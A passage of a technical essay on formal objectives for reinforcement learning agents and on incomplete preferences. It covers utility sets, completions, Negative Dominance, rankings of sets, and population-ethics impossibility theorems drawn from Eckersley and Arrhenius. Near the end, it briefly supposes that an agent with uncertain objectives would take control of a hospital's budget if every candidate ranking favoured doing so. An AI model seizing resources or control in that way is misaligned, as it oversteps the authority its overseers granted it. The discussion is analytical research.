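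| Regularised reward | Discounted total, adjusted for how the policy spreads its choices | Markov reward |
| Outer nonlinear reward | Any function of the expected total | Markov reward |
| Function of histories; inner nonlinear reward; inner multi-objective reward | Expected value of any function of the history | Markov reward, limit average, temporal logic, reward machines |
| Function of lotteries; function of step frequencies; outer multi-objective reward | Any number for each lottery over histories | Everything above |
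| Function of policies | Any number for each policy | Everything above |
| Order on lotteries; order on step frequencies; generalised multi-objective reward | Any complete order of the lotteries | Everything above except functions of policies |
| Order on policies | Any complete order of the policies | Everything |

"Inner" functions apply to each history before averaging, and "outer" functions apply to the averages. Robots that balance two objectives behave differently depending on which kind they use.

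A robot beside a one-way door shows what temporal logic and limit-average reward can add. Under each policy, the robot goes through with a fixed probability $\alpha$ each minute and can never come back. The designer wants it to stay outside forever, and considers all policies with $\alpha$ above 0 equally bad because under each of them the robot is certain to go through eventually. Temporal logic expresses this with the statement "the robot never goes through", which has probability 1 if $\alpha = 0$ and 0 otherwise. Limit-average reward can also express it by giving the robot 1 point for each minute outside.

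A discounted Markov reward can't produce this ranking. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for going through and the discount factor is 0.9. If it goes through at once, it loses the full point, but with $\alpha = 0.001$ the expected loss is only about 0.01. Whatever the rewards are, the value of the policy approaches that of never going through as $\alpha$ approaches 0. So if all the policies with positive $\alpha$ tie, never going through has to tie with them.

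But this comparison requires a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, if going through carries a penalty of 1, the expected total equals minus the probability of ever going through, which gives exactly the ranking the designer wants. That ranking is also debatable, since a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of going through each minute will probably stay outside for more than a year.

Temporal logic and limit-average reward also can't express some objectives. A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a history, so when nothing is random, it can't rank delivering three parcels above two and two above one. A long-run average ignores any finite period, so it gives a robot no reason to avoid breaking a vase on its first day. Temporal logic, limit-average reward, reward machines, regularised reward and outer nonlinear reward can each express a ranking that the other four can't.

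Generalised multi-objective rewards and functions of policies, two of the more expressive formalisms in the table, can each express objectives that the other can't. Suppose a policy makes a robot careful with probability $x$ in one room and helpful with probability $y$ in another, and any extra care outranks any amount of help. The pairs $(x, y)$ fill a square, and a function that gives each policy a single number can't preserve their lexicographic order, for the reason given earlier for ranked lists. A generalised multi-objective reward can use that order directly. However, a function of policies can distinguish between an honest and a dishonest clerk who never handle cash, while a multi-objective reward can't because it only orders lotteries.

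Generalised multi-objective reward also covers a proposal in Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. Miura gives each objective a lower limit and accepts a policy if it meets every limit. Two such rewards solve the music task for policies that don't randomise. One counts the rooms with music and has a limit of 1, and the other counts them negatively and has a limit of −1, so the robot must play in exactly one room. But a robot that tosses a separate coin in each room also passes, because it plays in one room on average, even though half the time it plays in both or neither. Miura shows that some sets of acceptable policies remain impossible to express, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a set to be expressible.

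### What expressive power costs

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Its proofs cover only expressivity, so the claim about optimisation is a judgement, and the paper lists the trade-off between expressivity and ease of optimisation as future work. Skalse and Abate are fairly optimistic about particular cases. They point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some modal tasks, and suggest that gradient methods could handle any smooth function of several expected totals.

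Some of the proofs rely on resources that no computer has. Inner nonlinear reward matches arbitrary functions of histories because one real number can encode an entire history. For example, if ringing a bell earns 1, silence earns 0 and the discount factor is 0.1, then "ring, silence, ring, ring" totals 1.011, and a function can recover the history from the digits. A standard computer number holds about 16 digits, so the encoding fails after about 16 steps. Outer multi-objective reward matches functions of lotteries by using a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. An agent with four actions and twenty yes-or-no facts to observe would need about 4.4 trillion rewards.

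The restriction to stationary policies also affects how the formalisms rank by expressiveness, because once policies can use memory, orders on step frequencies no longer cover everything that reward machines can express. Suppose one robot tosses a coin in the kitchen to decide whether to play music, then does the opposite in the study, while another tosses a separate coin in each room. Both play music half the time in each room, so any order on step frequencies treats them as equal. A reward machine can record the choice made in the kitchen and reward only the opposite choice in the study, which ranks the first robot higher.

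More expressive power isn't always useful. When an environment allows only finitely many histories, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that a complete order on lotteries violates independence or continuity if no function of histories can express it. The paper raises the question of whether there is much to gain from formalisms more expressive than functions of histories. One plausible gain is the ability to express strict priorities, which violate only continuity. But a formalism that allows every complete order on lotteries also allows the bell-ringing objective, which has no optimal policy in Colaço Carr and colleagues' sense.

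All 17 formalisms produce complete orders, because the paper's definition of an objective requires one. Even the formalism in the last row of the table, which "can express everything", cannot leave two policies incomparable. The comparison therefore doesn't cover objectives like that of a designer who ranks one policy above another only when it does at least as well on every objective, and leaves the remaining pairs unranked.

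## Incomplete preferences as sets of utility functions

A designer who ranks one policy above another only when it does at least as well on every objective needs an incomplete order, which can leave some pairs of policies unranked. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves suggested in 1947 that it may be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two options she prefers nor say that they are equally desirable (quoted in Rudloff and Ulus, 2020, *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences*). Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed the first systematic utility theory for such preferences. He thought that all the axioms describe real people badly, but completeness was the one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Lederman, 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative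 Dominance*).

### The small-improvement test

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, imagine Patricia, who is choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker. Art offers creative freedom, while banking offers financial security and travel. Neither life seems better for her overall. They aren't tied either, because adding 1,000 dollars to the artist's salary would break a tie, but it doesn't settle which life is better for her.

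Two utility functions can reproduce this pattern. Suppose $f$ gives more weight to freedom and $s$ gives more weight to security, and Patricia considers one life at least as good as another if and only if it scores at least as high on both. Let the scores $(f, s)$ be A = (3, 1) for art, B = (1, 3) for banking and A⁺ = (3.1, 1.1) for the better-paid artist's life. A⁺ beats A on both functions, but B neither beats nor is beaten by either of them. A and B are therefore incomparable, not tied. A large enough pay rise would still make the artist's life better than banking. If the rise added 2 to each score instead of 0.1, the artist's life would be at (5, 3) and would beat B.

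The test is less conclusive for a real person. Her preferences, like those of the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra grain of sugar, might be too coarse to reflect small differences. One life might also be better without her knowing which, or "better" might be too vague to settle the case. Chang accepts that the test alone doesn't establish incomparability, because vagueness could also explain the result, and she argues separately against that explanation.

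Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par", and does not conclude that such lives are incomparable. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, adds that a justified choice must rest on some comparison of the options, so if the options in hard choices were incomparable, no choice between them could be justified. In the notation used here, parity and incomparability look the same, since in both cases neither $A \succsim B$ nor $B \succsim A$ holds. A designer who thinks they call for different behaviour has to record the difference separately.

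### One utility or many

Aumann looked for a single utility function that respects an incomplete order in one direction:

$$A \succ B \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_A[u] > \mathbb{E}_B[u].$$

The converse need not hold. For Patricia, $u = f + s$ works, and it assigns 4 to both A and B and 4.2 to A⁺. But someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that A and B are tied and that A⁺ beats B. As McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) point out in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, a one-way utility does not fully describe an incomplete order.

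Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, withdrew one of his theorems as stated. He repaired it by assuming either that finitely many linear functions define the order or that the order meets a stronger continuity condition. Fishburn (1975), in *Bounded One-Way Expected Utility*, gave conditions for a one-way utility that rule out cycles in preferences but don't require transitivity.

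A set of utility functions $\mathcal{U}$ keeps the information that a single function loses:

$$A \succsim B \iff \mathbb{E}_A[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_B[u] \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

Transitivity and independence hold because they hold for each function separately. Continuity in its original form fails. The option (1, 2) lies between (0, 0) and (3, 3), but $f$ and $s$ assign equal values to every mixture of those two, so no mixture is exactly as good as (1, 2). A weaker rule, mixture continuity, survives. If Y mixed with any chance of X, however small, is better than Z, then Y is at least as good as Z.

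For finitely many outcomes, these rules are also enough to guarantee a utility set. Write each lottery as a list of probabilities, and subtract B's list from A's to get a difference, $A - B$. Mixing both lotteries with C in the same proportion only shrinks this difference, so under independence the ranking depends only on its direction. With transitivity as well, the sum of two favourable differences is favourable. The favourable differences thus form a convex cone, which is a wedge with its point at zero, and mixture continuity ensures that the wedge contains its own boundary. Any such wedge is the overlap of regions on one side of flat cuts through zero. Each cut is a utility function, because lying on its favourable side means that

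$$\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,u(x_i) \ge 0.$$

If the order is complete and continuous, the wedge of improvements fills half the space and one utility function is enough, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A strict priority also fills half the space, but its wedge lacks part of its boundary, so no set of real-valued utility functions represents it. With four or more outcomes, the wedge can be a round cone, which no finite set of utility functions can represent. A designer who writes down a short list of objectives is therefore assuming more than the axioms require.

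Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the corresponding theorem for any compact metric space of prizes, such as all sums of money from 0 to a million dollars. Their continuity condition is closedness, which means that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its partner in another, and both sequences approach a limit, the first limit is at least as good as the second. The utility set is unique in the sense that two sets represent the same order exactly when they generate the same functions through positive multiples, sums, added constants and limits. For example, adding the average of $f$ and $s$ to Patricia's set doesn't change the order it represents.

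*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends such results to lotteries with finitely many prizes from an arbitrary set. It also gives a representation for relations that satisfy independence but may lack transitivity and continuity. The geometry suggests that this works because several wedges can cover the favourable directions, which need not form a single wedge without transitivity. Each wedge has its own set of utility functions, and A is at least as good as B if every function in at least one set gives A at least as much expected utility as B.

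### How much continuity is enough

McCarthy and colleagues ask when independence and mixture continuity guarantee a utility set for preferences on a mixture space, a collection whose members can be mixed in any proportion. The answer depends on the space's dimension, the number of independent directions in which its members can differ. Lotteries over $n$ outcomes have dimension $n - 1$. If each lottery has finitely many prizes from an infinite numbered list, the dimension is infinite but countable. If the prizes can instead be any sum of money in some range, the dimension is uncountable.

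In spaces of countable dimension, every order that satisfies independence and mixture continuity has a utility set. In every space of uncountable dimension, some order satisfies both conditions but has no utility set.

The counterexample adapts a construction that Victor Klee published in 1953. It involves a trader who faces uncountably many goods and one extra item, $b_0$. For any $n$, she considers $b_0$ together with $1/n^2$ units of each of $n$ different goods at least as good as nothing, and likewise for combinations of these bundles. She does not consider $b_0$ alone at least as good as nothing.

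Any utility function that agrees with her about the bundles must still give $b_0$ a value of at least 0. With uncountably many goods, infinitely many of them have values between $-N$ and $N$ for some number $N$. A bundle with $n$ of those goods adds at most $n \times N/n^2 = N/n$ to the value of $b_0$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. If $b_0$ had a negative value, so would some bundle. So any utility set that fits the bundles ranks $b_0$ at least as high as nothing, contrary to the trader's order.

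With countably many goods, a suitable utility exists. Give the $k$th good the value $2k - 1$ and $b_0$ the value −1. The values of any $n$ goods sum to at least $n^2$, because the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. Every bundle is then worth at least 0, while $b_0$ alone is worth less.

For uncountable dimensions, McCarthy and colleagues add a condition called countable domination. Each preference can be treated as a gap in value between a better option and a worse one. The condition requires a countable list of gaps such that, for every gap in the order, some finite multiple of a gap on the list is at least as large. The Archimedean axiom is much stronger, because it requires every gap from a strict preference to have a finite multiple at least as large as any other gap. Mixture continuity and countable domination together guarantee a utility set.

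Countable domination is sufficient for a utility set to exist, but not necessary. Suppose the options are infinite sequences of numbers, and one is at least as good as another if it is at least as high in every position. Each position gives a utility function, so a utility set exists. But countable domination fails, because for any countable list of gaps, some sequence outgrows every gap on it.

McCarthy and colleagues know of no condition that is both necessary and sufficient, apart from trivial ones. Closedness, defined for their general spaces, is necessary, but they leave open whether it is sufficient. They partly answered a question from Dubra and colleagues by showing that mixture continuity can't replace closedness in the 2004 theorem when there are infinitely many prizes. Nobody has settled whether an intermediate condition would be enough, in which one side of the comparison approaches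 a limit while the other stays fixed. None of this affects an agent with finitely many possible histories, because Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells proved in 1998 that mixture continuity is enough in finite dimensions.

### Filling the gaps

Jeffrey fell back on requiring only that a person be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules. This is always possible if the preferences form a preorder that satisfies independence.

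Take any incomparable pair, declare A at least as good as B, and add everything that transitivity and independence then imply. Each favourable difference now has the form $c + \lambda(A - B)$, where $c$ was already favourable and $\lambda$ is at least 0. Could this overturn an old strict preference? If it did, there would be a difference $d$ that was favourable before, while its reverse, $-d$, was unfavourable before and is favourable now. So $-d = c + \lambda(A - B)$ with $\lambda$ above 0, and rearranging gives

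$$B - A = \frac{c + d}{\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side was favourable from the start, so B was at least as good as A, which contradicts the assumption that they were incomparable.

Repeating this step produces a complete order that satisfies independence. When there are infinitely many gaps, the proof uses the axiom of choice, so it shows that a completion exists but not how to find one. Edward Szpilrajn proved the version for orders without lotteries in 1930.

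Settling one comparison can settle others. Suppose Patricia is also considering teaching, C = (1.9, 1.9), which is incomparable with both A and B. A coin flip between A and B is worth (2, 2), so it is better than C. If she now decides that art is at least as good as banking, then art is at least as good as the coin flip, and therefore better than teaching. Her utility set changes from $\{f, s\}$ to $\{f, f+s\}$, and banking and teaching remain incomparable. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a proposal by Dubra and Ok that starts from this kind of inference, in which a person knows some comparisons intuitively and works out others from them.

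A completion is rarely unique. Any weighted sum $wf + (1-w)s$, with $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, completes Patricia's order and satisfies all four original axioms. With $w = 0.6$, art scores 2.2 and banking 1.8, and with $w = 0.4$ the scores are reversed. If $w = 1$, some strict preferences disappear. For example, (3, 2) and (3, 1) tie, although the first is better. Using $s$ to break such ties gives $f$ strict priority, which violates continuity.

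For some orders, every completion loses continuity. McCarthy and colleagues construct an order that can be represented by a set of utility functions but contains an uncountable sequence of options, each strictly worse than all the earlier ones. No single real-valued utility function can preserve that ranking because, as with ranked lists, there are only countably many fractions to separate the options' utilities.

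### Choosing without a best option

A utility set does not tell Patricia which life to choose. Art, banking and teaching are all maximal, because none of the others beats any of them. A stricter rule permits only those options that some weighting of $f$ and $s$ ranks best. If $f$ has weight $w$, the scores are

$$A: 1 + 2w, \qquad B: 3 - 2w, \qquad C: 1.9.$$

The higher of the scores for A and B is always at least 2, so no weighting ranks teaching best.

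That counts against teaching, because however Patricia decides to weigh freedom against security, she will then prefer either art or banking to teaching. But she hasn't decided yet, and for now she prefers neither of them to teaching. If she can toss a coin to choose between art and banking, the rules no longer disagree. The coin toss is then an option that she prefers to teaching, so teaching is no longer maximal.

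Rudloff and Ulus cite a general result of this kind for convex problems, which include those where the agent can randomise freely. If no alternative is strictly higher than a given option on every utility function, then some weighting of the functions ranks that option best, though it may give some functions no weight. So a robot that can choose its policy at random loses little under the stricter rule, and for each weighting it only has to solve an ordinary decision problem with one reward. Keeping every maximal plan can be much harder. Suppose the robot makes ten successive choices, each adding points to either $f$ or $s$, and the number of points doubles each time. All 1,024 plans have the same combined total, so none beats another. Independence still allows the robot to discard any continuation that another one beats, but in this example no continuation beats another.

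Teaching, like Vamplew and colleagues' balanced plan, is not optimal under any weighted sum. A coin flip between the two lopsided plans has a higher average score on both objectives than the balanced plan, but this makes it better only if the scores are utilities. If they are raw totals, a designer can reasonably reject the coin flip because they value balance within each history.

### Can a lottery beat what none of its prizes beats?

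Patricia prefers the coin flip to teaching, but the flip will give her either art or banking, and she prefers neither to teaching. Lederman considers this a serious problem. He proposes Negative Dominance, under which one lottery can be strictly better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is strictly better than some outcome of the second. For complete preferences, Negative Dominance is equivalent to a dominance principle that everyone accepts.

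Lederman shows that the problem doesn't depend on utility sets. Imagine a shopper who likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. She is neutral about risk when only one fruit varies. Writing (apples, oranges) for the change in what she owns, the argument runs as follows:

1. An even gamble between (2, 0) and (−2, 0) is as good as no change, and so is one between (0, 2) and (0, −2). By independence, a lottery with equal chances of all four changes is as good as no change.
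2. Replacing (−2, 0) with (−2, 2) and (0, −2) with (2, −2) improves the lottery, so it is now better than no change.
3. Both (0, 2) and (−2, 2) add two oranges, so an even gamble between them is as good as (−1, 2). Similarly, an even gamble between (2, 0) and (2, −2) is as good as (2, −1).
4. By independence, an even gamble between (−1, 2) and (2, −1) is better than no change.

But she doesn't prefer either of those trades to making no change, so Negative Dominance fails. As long as both trades are incomparable with making no change, she must therefore give up either independence or Negative Dominance. Lederman develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and a weaker form of independence, and proves it consistent.

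Tarsney and colleagues use the same conflict to argue for completeness. Suppose a coin toss determines the careers of two people like Patricia. In the first lottery, heads makes the first person an artist and the second a banker, and tails swaps their jobs. In the second lottery, heads makes both of them better-paid artists and tails makes both of them bankers. Each person has the same chance of becoming a banker in both lotteries, but the second pays artists more, so it seems better for everyone. If we add up their utilities, the first lottery always gives (4, 4), while the second gives either (6.2, 2.2) or (2, 6), for an average of (4.1, 4.1). Yet neither outcome of the second lottery is better than (4, 4). The conflict would not arise if art and banking were comparable.

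Tarsney and colleagues think defenders of incomparability will most naturally reject Negative Dominance, especially if they regard gaps as indeterminacy between complete rankings. This is a good reply for a designer who uses a utility set in that way, because the second lottery will turn out better however she settles the weights. Giving up independence would also undermine step-by-step planning.

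A stronger version of the principle, which compares the prizes separately for each way the coin could land, is less plausible. Let B⁺ = (1.1, 3.1) be a slightly better banker's life, and compare a gamble that gives A on heads and B on tails with one that gives B⁺ on heads and A⁺ on tails. Patricia has no preference between the two gambles' prizes on heads or on tails, so the stronger principle wrongly implies that the second gamble is not better, even though it offers the same chances of art and banking with improved versions of both. Negative Dominance doesn't imply this, because Patricia prefers A⁺ to A.

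### Rules for breaking the deadlock

If an agent may choose any maximal option each time, it can swap A⁺ for B and then B for A, which is a money pump. To prevent such drift or to get a definite answer, a designer can add a rule, such as one that favours the status quo. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes a model by Masatlioglu and Ok in which the agent chooses a designated status quo option whenever options are incomparable, so Patricia would remain a teacher if she already was one.

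Another rule is caution, which judges each option by its worst score. Art and banking get 1 each and teaching gets 1.9, so Patricia becomes a teacher, although no weighting would recommend teaching. Like ranking policies by their lowest expected total, this rule breaks independence. The scores also depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of each utility function. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* avoids this dependence when the prizes are sums of money. For each utility function, it finds the certain sum that is as good as the lottery, then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. This produces a complete order from the same set of utility functions and fits the preference for sure things that many people show in Allais's gambles.

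### Uncertain facts and unsettled values

Patricia knows the facts about both lives, but her values don't settle the choice. Someone with complete preferences over outcomes may also be unable to rank two options because she is unsure how likely the outcomes are. The economist Truman Bewley modelled this case in 1986 with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. One option beats another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution.

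Patricia is offered a bet that wins 10 dollars if it rains and loses 10 dollars if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is anywhere from 40% to 60%, the bet is worth between −2 and 2 dollars on average, so it is incomparable with not betting. If a forecast narrows the range to between 55% and 60%, the bet is worth at least 1 dollar and she should take it. But she couldn't learn from a forecast how much freedom matters. Similarly, a robot could test whether a floor is slippery, but it would have to ask someone how much a vase is worth compared with a minute's delay.

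*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls these two sources "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes", and gives axioms for the case in which only tastes are unsettled. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (1995) and Robert Nau (2006) allow both to be unsettled. Karni and Vierø propose separate measures of how incomplete a person's beliefs and tastes are, and ways of eliciting them that give her an incentive to answer honestly.

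When both probabilities and utilities are unsettled, a designer who keeps a separate set of each can rank options differently from one who keeps a set of probability-utility pairs. For example, two advisers might consider a plan that produces X if it rains and Y if it doesn't. One gives rain a probability of 0.8 and values X at 1 and Y at −1. The other gives rain a probability of 0.2 and values X at −1 and Y at 1. Each expects the plan to be worth 0.6, so under both pairs it beats doing nothing, which is worth 0. Separate sets also allow the first adviser's probability to be combined with the second's utilities, which makes the plan worth −0.6 and therefore incomparable with doing nothing. This seems the better verdict if the advisers agree only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out.

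Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues define two kinds of preference using the same set of probability distributions. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set, a standard that can leave some pairs of options unranked. "Subjectively rational" preferences are complete and rank options by their lowest expected utility across the set. An agent could use the stricter standard for claims it has to justify to others, and the more cautious one when it has to act even though the first gives no ranking.

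### Gaps together with strict priorities

The utility functions in a set don't have to take real numbers as values. McCarthy and colleagues cite Marcus Pivato (2013), who used values in a linearly ordered abelian group, a collection whose members can be added, subtracted and put in a complete order that addition preserves. One example is lists of numbers compared by their first entry, with later entries used only to break ties. A set of functions with such values can represent strict priorities as well as gaps in preferences.

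Suppose a delivery robot should give strict priority to avoiding injuries, but its designer has not decided how to weigh parcels delivered against energy saved. She can use two ranked lists of criteria. Both put injury risk first, but one puts parcels second and the other puts energy second. A plan is at least as good as another only if it ranks at least as high under both lists. A safer plan is therefore always better. When two plans are equally safe, one is better only if it does at least as well on both parcels and energy, and better on at least one.

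With finitely many outcomes, a set of ranked lists of utility functions can represent any preorder that satisfies independence. If the preorder leaves two options unranked, some completions rank the first higher and others rank the second higher, so the only rankings that all completions share are those in the preorder. Each completion satisfies independence, so by Hausner's theorem it has a finite ranked list. Together, these lists represent the original preferences without any assumption of completeness or continuity.

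## Ranking sets and populations: where a complete order is impossible

A designer can make a preorder over lotteries complete and still keep transitivity and independence, but may have to give up other rules. Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, give two modest rules for ranking sets of options that an incomplete order can satisfy but no complete order can.

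### Six options and two rules

Suppose a committee is electing a chair from six candidates, and its voting rule sometimes returns several winners. A tie-break then picks one of them, but nobody knows how it works. Vera ranks the candidates from 1, the worst, to 6, the best. She now has to decide whether she would rather have the tie-break choose from {2, 5} or from {3}. Kannai and Peleg want her ranking of sets to be transitive and to obey two further rules:

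- *Dominance.* Adding an option that is better than every member of a set makes the set strictly better. Adding an option that is worse than every member makes it strictly worse.
- *Set independence.* If A is strictly better than B, then A with a new option added is at least as good as B with the same option added.

*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) calls both rules very plausible under "complete uncertainty", when the chooser has no idea how likely each member is.

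Together the rules make every set exactly as good as the pair of its worst and best members. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} ties with {1, 4}. By dominance, {4} beats {3, 4}, which beats {2, 3, 4}, so adding 1 to {4} and to {2, 3, 4} leaves {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. Dominance also implies that {1, 2, 3} beats {1, 2}, which beats {1}, so adding 4 to {1, 2, 3} and to {1} leaves {1, 2, 3, 4} at least as good as {1, 4}. The same argument works for any set of three or more options.

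Now suppose that {2, 5} beats {3}. Adding 6 to both gives

$$\{2,5,6\} \succsim \{3,6\}.$$

Each of these sets ties with any other that has the same worst and best members, so {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}. But 2 is worse than everything in {3, 4, 5, 6}, so by dominance, adding 2 to that set makes it worse. This contradiction shows that {2, 5} does not beat {3}.

If Vera's order is complete, {3} must then be at least as good as {2, 5}. Since {4} beats {3}, it also beats {2, 5}. Adding 1 to both gives

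$$\{1,4\} \succsim \{1,2,5\},$$

and so {1, 2, 3, 4} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. But 5 is better than everything in {1, 2, 3, 4}, so adding it should have made the set better. No complete order of the sets obeys both rules.

The proof uses completeness only once, to get from "{2, 5} does not beat {3}" to "{3} is at least as good as {2, 5}". If Vera leaves those two sets incomparable, the second contradiction doesn't arise. Kannai and Peleg describe an incomplete order that leaves them incomparable. In this order, one set is at least as good as another if and only if its worst and best members are at least as good as the other's worst and best members, respectively. Dominance holds because adding a new best option improves the set's best member without changing its worst, while adding a new worst option lowers its worst member without changing its best. Set independence holds because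 adding the same option to both sets can't make the better set's worst or best member worse than the other set's.

This order depends only on the worst and best candidates in each set. Vera therefore has to treat {1, 2, 6} and {1, 5, 6} as equally good, although 5 is a much better candidate than 2. Leaving more pairs of sets unranked would not remove these ties, because the argument for them does not assume completeness.

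*Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) points out that a stronger form of set independence, in which a strict preference between two sets stays strict after the same option is added to both, conflicts with dominance even for incomplete orders. Three options are enough to show this, with 3 ranked above 2 and 2 above 1. Dominance ranks {3} above {2, 3}, so adding 1 to both puts {1, 3} above {1, 2, 3}. Dominance also ranks {1, 2} above {1}, so adding 3 to both puts {1, 2, 3} above {1, 3}, which contradicts the first result.

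### Ways round the theorem

Vera could treat a set as a lottery in which every member has the same chance. If each candidate's number is its utility, {4} has an expected utility of 4 and {2, 5} has an expected utility of 3.5. Adding candidate 1 to both sets changes these values to 2.5 and about 2.67, which reverses the order and violates set independence.

Her ranking is reasonable because candidate 1 has half the probability when added to {4}, but only a third when added to {2, 5}. Independence for lotteries applies to mixtures in the same proportion, and her ranking satisfies it. So a designer whose system can estimate probabilities has little reason to accept set independence, and the theorem gives her no reason to leave gaps in the ranking.

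A cautious rule that uses no probabilities fails in the same way. Suppose Vera compares sets by their worst members and uses the best members only to break ties. Then {3} beats {2, 5}, but adding 1 to both sets makes their worst members tie, so {1, 2, 5} beats {1, 3}.

Whether dominance is reasonable also depends on what the set stands for. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, surveys rankings of sets under several interpretations, including sets as menus from which a person will later choose. If Vera could pick the chair herself, she would have no reason to think a set worse because it had an extra bad candidate.

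An agent that doesn't have to rank every set may also be able to avoid the conflict. The 2021 paper of the same name shows that leaving out a single set can be enough, if it is the right one. Without {1, 2}, a complete order can satisfy both rules and rank single options correctly. The chain from {1} to {1, 2, 3} passes through {1, 2}, so the argument for the ties breaks down. Leaving out a set that contains both 1 and 6 makes no difference, because the proof never uses such a set. For an arbitrary collection of sets, a computer can quickly check whether some incomplete order obeys both rules. The same question about complete orders is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

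### Populations of different sizes

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for incomplete objectives on ethical grounds. One of his examples is a system that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. Its decisions affect how long people live, how well they live and how many children they have, so its objective has to compare populations of different sizes.

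Ranking populations by total welfare, the obvious measure, implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better. Philosophers have looked for a ranking that avoids this without implying something worse, and have proved theorems showing that several attractive conditions can't all hold. Eckersley takes the following four conditions from work by Gustaf Arrhenius. Each applies when other things are equal.

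- *Quality.* There is at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- *Inequality Aversion.* Take any three welfare levels, and any population at the highest of them. There is a larger population at the lowest level such that putting everyone in both populations at the middle level would be at least as good.
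- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations have the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it has higher welfare than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- *Dominance Addition.* Raising the welfare of everyone in a population while adding lives with positive welfare does not make it worse.

To see the conflict, let W be a population of the kind that Quality describes, say ten people at level 100. Raise them to 101 and add the number of people at level 1 that Inequality Aversion calls for, say 1,000. Call the result X. Let Y be 1,010 people at level 2, and Z be 1,010 people at level 3. Then

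$$W \succsim Z \succ Y \succsim X.$$

The first comparison follows from Quality, the next from Egalitarian Dominance and the last from Inequality Aversion. Transitivity then implies that W is better than X, which contradicts Dominance Addition.

This proof doesn't assume completeness. The four conditions supply every comparison it needs, so an incomplete order can't satisfy them all either. Arrhenius makes this point explicitly in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999). His theorem there uses five conditions and requires only a preorder, whereas one of his earlier theorems assumed that populations differing only in size and welfare are always comparable.

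Vera could keep both of her rules for sets in full by leaving some pairs unranked, but for populations, leaving pairs unranked helps only if the designer also weakens her rules.

### How many gaps it takes

Eckersley weakens the conditions. If a condition requires W to be at least as good as Z, he counts it as "uncertainly satisfied" when W and Z are incomparable, and as violated only when Z is better. He then proves that when such conditions form a circle, at least two of them have to be uncertain.

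Leaving only one pair unranked is never enough, because transitivity then ranks that pair. Suppose a designer leaves only W and Z unranked, and reads Dominance Addition as requiring X to be at least as good as W. Then Z is better than Y, Y is at least as good as X, and X is at least as good as W. By transitivity, Z is better than W, which violates Quality.

She must therefore either break one condition outright or leave at least two comparisons open. Ranking populations by total welfare, for example, breaks Quality and keeps the other three. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which condition to give up. He adds that learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete order.

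He also considers an agent that assigns probabilities to complete orders, as if one of them were correct but nobody knew which. Every complete order violates at least one of the $n$ conditions in a circle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one condition is therefore violated with probability $1/n$ or more. With the four conditions above, the designer can't get all four probabilities below 25%.

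An agent that assigns each action a probability of being best could take the most probable one when its lead is large enough, and otherwise ask a person. For an agent with an incomplete order, Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random or searching for a clearly better action. He considers none of these ideal. Doing nothing is a particularly doubtful default in a hospital, where it is also an action and can be incomparable with the others.

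Eckersley conjectures, but does not prove, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will leave other agents' power alone unless the other agents threaten a wide range of objectives. This is doubtful if the agent prefers one action to another whenever all the candidate orders agree, because it can then hold that preference even if it leaves other pairs of actions unranked. If taking control of the hospital's budget would help under every candidate order, the agent would still prefer to take it.

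### A neutral range from 0 to 10

Many people think that creating an extra person is often ethically neutral, at more than one level of welfare. The philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, explains why "neutral" can't mean "equally good". If adding a life at level 5 and adding the same life at level 6 were both as good as adding nobody, they would be equally good, but adding the life at level 6 is better. Adding nobody must therefore be incomparable with at least one of these additions.

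Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson worked out a rule with this result in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*. Let $w_i$ be person $i$'s welfare, and let $\nu$ be a neutral level, the welfare at which adding someone makes no difference. The value of a population is

$$\sum_i (w_i - \nu).$$

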